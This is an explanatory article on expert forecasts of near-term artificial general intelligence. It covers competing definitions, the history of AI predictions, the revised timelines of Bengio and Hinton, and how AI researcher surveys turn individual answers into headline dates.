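# Expert belief in near-term artificial general intelligence, and the researchers who doubt it

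## What it means to say that AGI may be near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. An AGI could do nearly any mental work, including work nobody had prepared it for, whereas a chess program or spam filter does only one job. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build an AGI. Researchers disagree about whether or when they will succeed. Some who expect a long wait still take seriously the possibility of near-term AGI, meaning AGI within about ten years of the forecast.

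The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the term first, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call a very strong model AGI.

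### AGI and its neighbours

Legg and Goertzel had in mind a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Their definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, as *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out, and later definitions differ on both. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares machines with a well-educated adult. It draws on the tests psychologists use on people, divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, and leaves out physical skill. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories.

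Researchers who survey the field mostly ask about something stricter. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work such as wiring a house, and a machine that outdid surgeons at ten times the price would not qualify. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same label for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. That definition is much easier to meet, so anyone comparing HLMI dates across surveys needs to check which one the respondents saw.

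Full automation of labour, the other survey term, is the point at which engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore any aspect of an occupation where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Labour could therefore be fully automatable while everybody still had a job. Respondents date HLMI and full automation of labour decades apart, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

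Specialists misread the wording too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told people to disregard deployment. The report's own distinction between three stages would have prevented this mistake. A capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Businesses then put it into products and daily work. Later still, it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

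Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every human on a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a far higher standard, under which a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The same paper defines AGI as reaching only the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Someone who thinks AGI is near may therefore have no view on when superintelligence will follow.

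### The levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to put the rival definitions of AGI on one scale. They reviewed nine, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and decided to rate what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally or whether it is on the market. The system needs no body, but it must be able to learn new skills and should ask for help when it needs it. Their scale measures the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The comparison with skilled adults matters because employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than picking them at random, as the writer Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?*

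| Level | Performance | Examples at a single task | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
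| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues place Legg's idea of AGI at Competent and OpenAI's closer to Exceptional. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already were AGI because they could do so many different things; that view corresponds to Emerging. People who say "AGI" may therefore mean anything from the first level to the fourth. Morris and colleagues offer no test, and they decline to specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

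### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from that omission. According to 虎嗅网, when Brockman was pressed on whether he was making a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

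Astra is plainly AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, since they thought much weaker models qualified. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, also counts it as AGI. Forrester had set a low bar for general intelligence thirteen months earlier, when it defined "competent AGI" as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision.

Astra is not HLMI, because it does not do every task better than human workers. The journalist 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?") that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. Astra also does not seem to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is outperforming people at most economically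 valuable work, although confirming this would require human workers' scores on the same tasks.

Under the educated-adult standard, an AI system must match an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) spells out this requirement, which means that exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for a missing memory. GPT-5 scored zero on lasting memory. 虎嗅网 reports a similar limitation in Astra, which can invent its own notation to get through an unfamiliar puzzle but then discards it and carries nothing over to the next task.

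Even with a fixed definition of AGI, the testing conditions matter. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize team, a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, but they admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The required reliability also matters. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it needs to succeed 80% of the time. The ARC Prize team does not claim that Astra is AGI.

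### Reading a forecast as a curve

Researchers call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A careful timeline is a curve rather than a single date, and it shows the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. The curve never falls, because an AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. It need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think that AGI will never come.

Few people have such a curve in mind, so Grace and colleagues ask each respondent for three points on it. Half the respondents get three dates and supply the probabilities, while the other half get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the dates. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and average the heights of all the curves year by year. The headline date is the year the averaged curve crosses 50%. This date can differ from the middle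 answer among the respondents' own 50% dates, but writers call both the "median forecast".

Suppose a researcher in December 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, 25% within twelve and 50% within twenty-five. Her median is 2051, which a journalist could fairly call a long timeline. But a gamma curve fitted to her three estimates implies about a 21% chance of near-term AGI, meaning AGI within ten years. A colleague has the same median but gives only a 1% chance within five years and 5% within twelve. A chart of medians would show no difference between them, yet they disagree sharply about whether anyone should prepare for AGI in the next decade.

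Calling near-term AGI a realistic possibility means that the curve is well above zero ten years out. How far above zero it has to be depends on the stakes. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is probable, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. "More likely than not" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the curve to have passed 50% by the date in question. The invented researcher accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and these views are consistent.

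An "expected date" summarizes the whole curve in one number, which depends on the method used. Her median is twenty-five years away, but the mean of her fitted curve is about thirty-three years away, because the curve has a long tail and reaches 90% only after some seventy years. The single most likely year is only about seven years away, though it has little more than a 2% chance. If she also thought that AGI might never arrive, the mean would be infinite. "She expects AGI in 2051" is therefore true only in the sense that she thinks AGI is as likely to come before that date as after it. Genewein and colleagues warn that, where growth may compound, uncertainty widens so fast that a mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making".

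Five years without AGI would not prove her wrong either, since she gave that outcome a 90% chance. By her figures, the chance of AGI arriving in the following seven years would then be 15 in 90, or about 17%.

### Who counts as an expert

The "experts" in this dispute include at least five kinds of people, and how far to trust each kind is a separate question from what they know. The big surveys go to people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, including some who work in industry. They know how current methods work and where they fail, but Grace and colleagues concede that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

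Researchers at the AI companies see models before the public does and have a better idea of what their employers will train next. Sarma and colleagues judge the leading laboratories best placed to track how much AI research is already automated, which outsiders can only infer from indirect signs. Safety researchers study how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it. Their work depends on how soon such AI will arrive, so some of them have thought about the timing for longer than almost anyone else and have built tools that others in the debate now use. For example, the evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated when the computing power available for AI would match reference points such as the capacity of the brain.

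Professional forecasters do not need to know any machine learning. Their skill is turning scattered evidence into reliable probabilities, and the best of them, called superforecasters, have demonstrated this skill mostly on geopolitical questions. They also need questions that can eventually be settled, so forecasting platforms such as Metaculus write concrete criteria for AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these narrower criteria lead to earlier predicted dates because they are easier to meet.

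Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be shorter for AGI. But economists usually forecast the last of the three stages, while computer scientists forecast the first. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

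## How near-term AGI became a serious opinion by 2023

The founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades, and saying so did not hurt their careers. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men were among the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Four of those ten were AI specialists, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

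In the usual history, funders lost patience with AI twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had delivered little, and later writers called the following years the first AI winter. Haigh thinks this winter is a myth. He points out that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. On the podcast network TWiT, he said the story came from insiders at a few elite laboratories that had lost easy government money.

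Haigh does accept that the second collapse happened. In the 1980s governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written rules, and Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build machines within ten years that could hold a casual conversation. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI entered a two-decade slump when the bubble burst.

By the 1990s many researchers were reluctant to give dates for human-level AI, or even to mention it, for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". They worked on problems such as speech recognition, where they could show measurable progress. Forecasts that Simon and Minsky had made in the 1960s were still discouraging researchers from talking about AGI in the mid-2000s, though the field's reputation for wild forecasts was largely out of date. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drawing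 on a study of old predictions by his colleague Muehlhauser (2016), concluded that researchers had been fairly circumspect since the 1970s.

### The few who kept the aim

Goertzel and Legg took up the term AGI during this slump because they wanted a name for the field's original aim. Goertzel helped start a series of conferences on AGI in 2008. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. OpenAI followed in 2015. Both companies set out to build general intelligence when most university researchers would not have used the phrase in a grant application.

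Investors were less embarrassed about AGI. Google bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers committed $1 billion. Meanwhile, the two main institutes that studied the risks of advanced AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Prominent researchers could still dismiss these risks with a joke. Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

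Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Ng's remark and said that he could find no systematic argument behind it. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could do this without being AGI, for example if it greatly accelerated science but could do little else.

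Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. His main argument was that a few general methods might underlie most mental skills, in which case one advance could bring many others, whereas progress would be slow and piecemeal if every skill needed its own algorithm. Neither neuroscience nor AI research could rule out such general methods, and the latest results favoured them. Deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from examples, had cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. The same approach had transformed speech recognition and helped a program beat one of the world's best Go players.

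Karnofsky's technical advisers then listed the kinds of reasoning machines still could not reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and no item clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be enough, and that he had no good reason to put the probability below 10%. He denied that he was simply refusing to rule things out, and for comparison gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same twenty years.

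The argument depends heavily on the people who looked for obstacles. The three advisers Karnofsky consulted most, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were his friends and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Most of the conversations were private, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. Open Philanthropy itself later called the view "very contentious". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has since cited the essay's length to show how much opinion has changed. By her count, it used 8,500 words to defend a one-in-ten chance.

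### Bigger models, predictable gains

Karnofsky had singled out unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, as a problem that might prove very hard and slow overall progress. Language models got past much of this problem because they learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text. The text itself supplies the right answers, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how language models improve with scale. They trained many models and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), data or computing power. When computing power is used efficiently, the loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so each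 tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about 11%. This improvement is small but predictable, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

The curve does not show what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few months later, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before. Users could teach it a new task by putting a few examples into the prompt. Although nobody had trained it specifically to add, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. People who already took AGI seriously saw this as evidence that size alone could produce new skills, while others concluded that the model had never quite learned to add.

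### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

Two years after GPT-3 and six months before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed their fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked people whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and then what share of the field they expected to agree. The second question matters because what researchers think their colleagues believe affects what they dare to say. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks her reviewers despise, even if most of them privately share her interest.

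| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem this century | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could in some real sense understand language | 51% | 49% |

The misjudgement about scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, when only about one in six did. Guesswork may explain some of this gap. Respondents chose among five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and someone with no idea will tend to choose the middle one, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. But guesswork cannot explain the answers about linguistic theory. Half of the respondents thought that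 explicit representations of language structure would be necessary for some important problems, and the average guess was more than ten points too low. Researchers did overestimate their field's support for scaling.

On AGI, however, respondents had predicted the split roughly correctly. Some 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. If a large majority had still been hiding their views to protect their reputations, the guesses should have been well below the true figures. By 2022, AGI was an ordinary controversy, at least in this field. Many respondents who thought it mattered also doubted the method that would soon make it seem close.

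Michael and colleagues count 327 respondents in their target group, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where arguments about scaling were most prominent. The survey let people use their own definition of AGI and did not ask when it would arrive, so a respondent could agree that recent models were a step towards AGI and still expect it in 2100.

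### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but GPT-4 also had skills that few outsiders expected. OpenAI reported that it scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored in the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez later reanalyzed the result and estimated that GPT-4 scored well below the top tenth, but still far above the previous model.

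Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that for most of his career he thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of advanced AI and understood the argument, but did not feel that it concerned his own work. Preparing also seemed premature, he writes. AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

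Yoshua Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually performed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 thinking and which Bengio had spent years trying to build into neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that he hoped would close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate for AGI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He told TIME that the adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring.

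Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave the US Senate a looser forecast that July. He defined human-level AI as comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks. He had previously expected it in a few decades to a century, and now expected it in a few years to a couple of decades. He reasonably inferred from GPT-4 that if reasoning improves when a company merely adds computing power, less may be missing than he had believed. His hopes for his own method are weaker evidence, since researchers are often too optimistic about projects they are still working on.

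Hinton changed his estimate in public over a few weeks, and his figures varied slightly between interviews. In March 2023 he told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, as Futurism reported. In early May, after leaving Google, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. In another interview that month, printed in Technology Times, he gave his new range as five to 20 years. He would not rule out one or two years, or 100.

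Hinton's reason had more to do with how networks compare with brains than with any particular feat of ChatGPT. He told The Spectator Australia that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than the networks he was building to imitate them. He now suspected the reverse. A large language model had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it held far more general knowledge than any one person, so its way of learning might be better. Digital networks also have an advantage that brains lack, because engineers can run many identical copies on different data and merge what each has learned. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports a comparison to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

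This argument is incomplete as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Copying and merging would help an AI that had reached human level to go further, but digital computers could already copy files perfectly in 1990, when Hinton expected a long wait. The evidence that artificial networks learn well was new in 2023. But a language model reads thousands of times as much text as a person, so its greater knowledge does not prove that it learns better.

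Bengio and Hinton both gave a range of five to 20 years, but their views differed. Bengio's 90% confidence implies at least a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2043. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, Hinton put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years at about 50%, according to Analytics India Magazine. Being smarter than people is a somewhat higher bar than matching them, which may explain part of the difference. Hinton's estimate had changed again by 2025, when he told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, as Fortune reported.

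Bengio told the Senate that LeCun had made the same revision, and that all three laureates now considered a timeline of a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He said Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought current systems had captured intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning. In another statement to senators, Bengio put the upper end of the laureates' shared range at "a few decades".

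The reversals also made it harder for other people to call the forecast ignorant, because two of the three people who won the Turing Award for the underlying technology had now made it. The Indianapolis Business Journal's report on the July hearing, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, described fears of AI surpassing human intelligence as having moved quickly from science fiction to the mainstream, after a handful of prominent researchers brought their timelines forward within six months. Hinton's departure from Google suggests that reputation had not been the only constraint on what people said. He told The Spectator Australia that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent, and that he wanted to be free of that.

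### "Sparks" and the claim that AGI was already here

Some researchers went further and argued that AGI had already partly or wholly arrived. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described several months of testing an early version of GPT-4. They distrusted standard benchmarks because the model might have seen the answers in training, so they invented unusual tasks. They asked it to write a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked it to draw a unicorn by writing graphics code, although it had learned from text. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, the model put it in the right place. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI.

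Critics objected to the method more than to the examples. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 had learned from, so outsiders could not tell which tasks were new to it. The version that Microsoft tested was not available to the public, so nobody could repeat the experiments exactly. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that without this information the work could not count as science, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University compared the paper to public relations in the format of research. Microsoft also had a financial interest in OpenAI, having invested billions of dollars in it. Bubeck and colleagues conceded that their approach was subjective and informal, and they listed serious failures: the model planned badly, made mistakes in simple arithmetic, invented facts and could not learn from experience. The examples show surprising breadth, but not how often the model would succeed on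 a fair sample of tasks.

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that the latest chatbots were already AGI, without the qualifier "early". They compared them to ENIAC, the American machine of 1945 that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it was already general, and later computers improved on it in other ways. They argued that chatbots were general too, because they could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task and several languages, and could follow instructions for jobs their makers had never considered. They suggested that people resisted the label partly because they were attached to rival theories of AI or to the idea that humans are special.

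The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. ENIAC could in principle carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory, so its faults were mainly speed and convenience. A chatbot that cannot retain what it learned yesterday will fail at many jobs however long it runs. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the essay had simply lowered the standard for AGI. The dispute is largely about the meaning of the term, since both sides agreed on much of what the models could and could not do. But ten years earlier, scientists as prominent as the two who wrote the essay would have risked ridicule for saying that AGI was even close.

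### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by several hundred people, though not by LeCun. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories, as Obsolete recounts.

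The organisers said they kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and they wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts shared them. They were trying to correct the kind of error Michael and colleagues had measured, in which people misjudge what their peers believe. A researcher who worried about advanced AI in private could now point to a public list of experts who shared the concern.

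Critics suspected the company heads of advertising the power of their own products, and some researchers thought the statement drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The statement is also weak evidence about timelines because it contains no date. Someone could have signed it while expecting AGI in 2080, or refused to sign while expecting a harmless AGI in 2028. The list of signatories shows that by mid-2023 experts could discuss human-level AI in public without losing standing, but only surveys that asked for dates, such as those of AI authors in 2022 and 2023, can show how soon the wider field expected it.

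## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The most quoted figure on researchers' timelines comes from a survey of 2,778 authors in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, down from 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. This suggests that opinion moved quickly after ChatGPT. But when other respondents in the 2023 survey were asked about nearly the same event in different words, their combined forecast put the 50% date at 2116. That larger gap suggests that most researchers have no firm date in mind, and that a question's wording can change their answers more than a year of events does.

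### Half a century of dates

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, ran one of the earliest surveys in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would reach adult human intelligence, with 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years as the options. Almost nobody chose ten years or less, and the rest were spread over the three longer options. The median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022. By then, Simon's 1965 forecast of twenty years was not the usual view in the field.

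The surveys of the early 2010s relied heavily on people who already took AGI seriously. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI in 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median date was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the most-cited authors, though only 29 of those 100 authors replied.

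Katja Grace and her colleagues changed the method in 2016 by writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. In 2017, Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, surveyed about 200 AI and robotics researchers and asked readers of the news site The Conversation the same questions. The readers expected human-level machines by 2039, more than twenty years before the experts did. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences Grace had used. AI Impacts, the research project Grace belongs to, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023.

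| Survey | Who answered | Response rate, where known | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | – | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | – | Human-level AI, judged by milestones such as a Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Most professions done as well as a typical person | 2040 |
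| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | HLMI: every task done better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | About 200 AI and robotics researchers | – | Most professions done as well as a typical person | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 conference authors | 17% for the whole questionnaire | Nearly all economically relevant tasks done better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
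| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same survey, other respondents | 15% | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Müller and Bostrom's date is the median of their respondents' own 50% dates, while AI Impacts reads its date off an averaged curve, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, who answered seems to have affected the dates in these surveys more than how demanding the definition was. Müller and Bostrom got 2040 with an easy definition, but Walsh used the same definition and got 2061 from AI researchers. AI Impacts also got 2061, using the very demanding HLMI definition.

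The date researchers forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although DeepMind's programs won at Go and GPT-3 was released in those years. Researchers answered as if progress had been about as fast as they expected. Then, in fourteen months, the forecast moved 13 years earlier.

### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues collected working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. In a small pilot, they offered some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied much more often, so the researchers then offered everyone $50 or a donation to charity. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each person only some of the questions. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is based on 1,714 answers, and the forecast for full automation of labour on 774.

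| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The new date probably reflects a real shift in opinion, not just a wider pool of respondents. The 2022 survey had covered only two of the six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at those two had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

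The date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the dates for the 32 narrower tasks repeated from the previous year's survey moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. This is partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left little room for a thirteen-year drop. But their answers about individual tasks fit poorly with their answers about HLMI. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. They gave HLMI an even chance within 24 years, although HLMI is supposed to cover every task. Both answers could be right if a machine could beat people at everything people can do and still fail at problems that have defeated them too. It is more likely that respondents never compared the two answers, since each of them saw only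 four of the tasks.

The median respondent thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow immediately after HLMI, giving a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years later, and a 60% chance after thirty years. These figures have barely changed since 2016. Respondents were also asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that this argument is about as likely to be right as wrong.

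Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Individual forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive range from a few years to centuries. But when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on its timing differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### How thousands of answers became one date

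The headline date is the year when the average of all respondents' curves reaches 50%. This method is sensible, but its result is easy to misread.

One researcher might think HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 10 years and another within 100, with each thinking the chance is the same in every year until it happens. The midpoint of their two dates is 55 years, but the average of their probability curves reaches 50% after only 26 years, when the first researcher's curve is at 84% and the second's is at 16%. Neither would have named 26 years. So the 2047 date does not mean that half of the respondents expect HLMI before then, and it may not be close to what any particular group of them believes.

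Averaging curves, unlike averaging dates, can handle people who answer "never". Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years, and a single one would have made an average of dates meaningless. On the averaged curve, someone who thinks HLMI will never come adds nothing to the height, whatever number is entered. The team also had to repair or discard some answers. Some people wrote "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, and 196 gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because if HLMI arrives by 2033, it has also arrived by 2043.

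### How many researchers take the next ten or twenty years seriously

The median date alone is a poor guide to near-term AGI, but fitting a curve to the 2023 survey's results gives an estimate for the following decade or two. A gamma curve that passes through 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 reaches about 25% in 2033 and 44% in 2043. The real averaged curve will have a somewhat different shape, but it must pass through the same two points, so these are reasonable estimates. The average respondent in 2023 thus gave roughly a one-in-four chance of HLMI within ten years.

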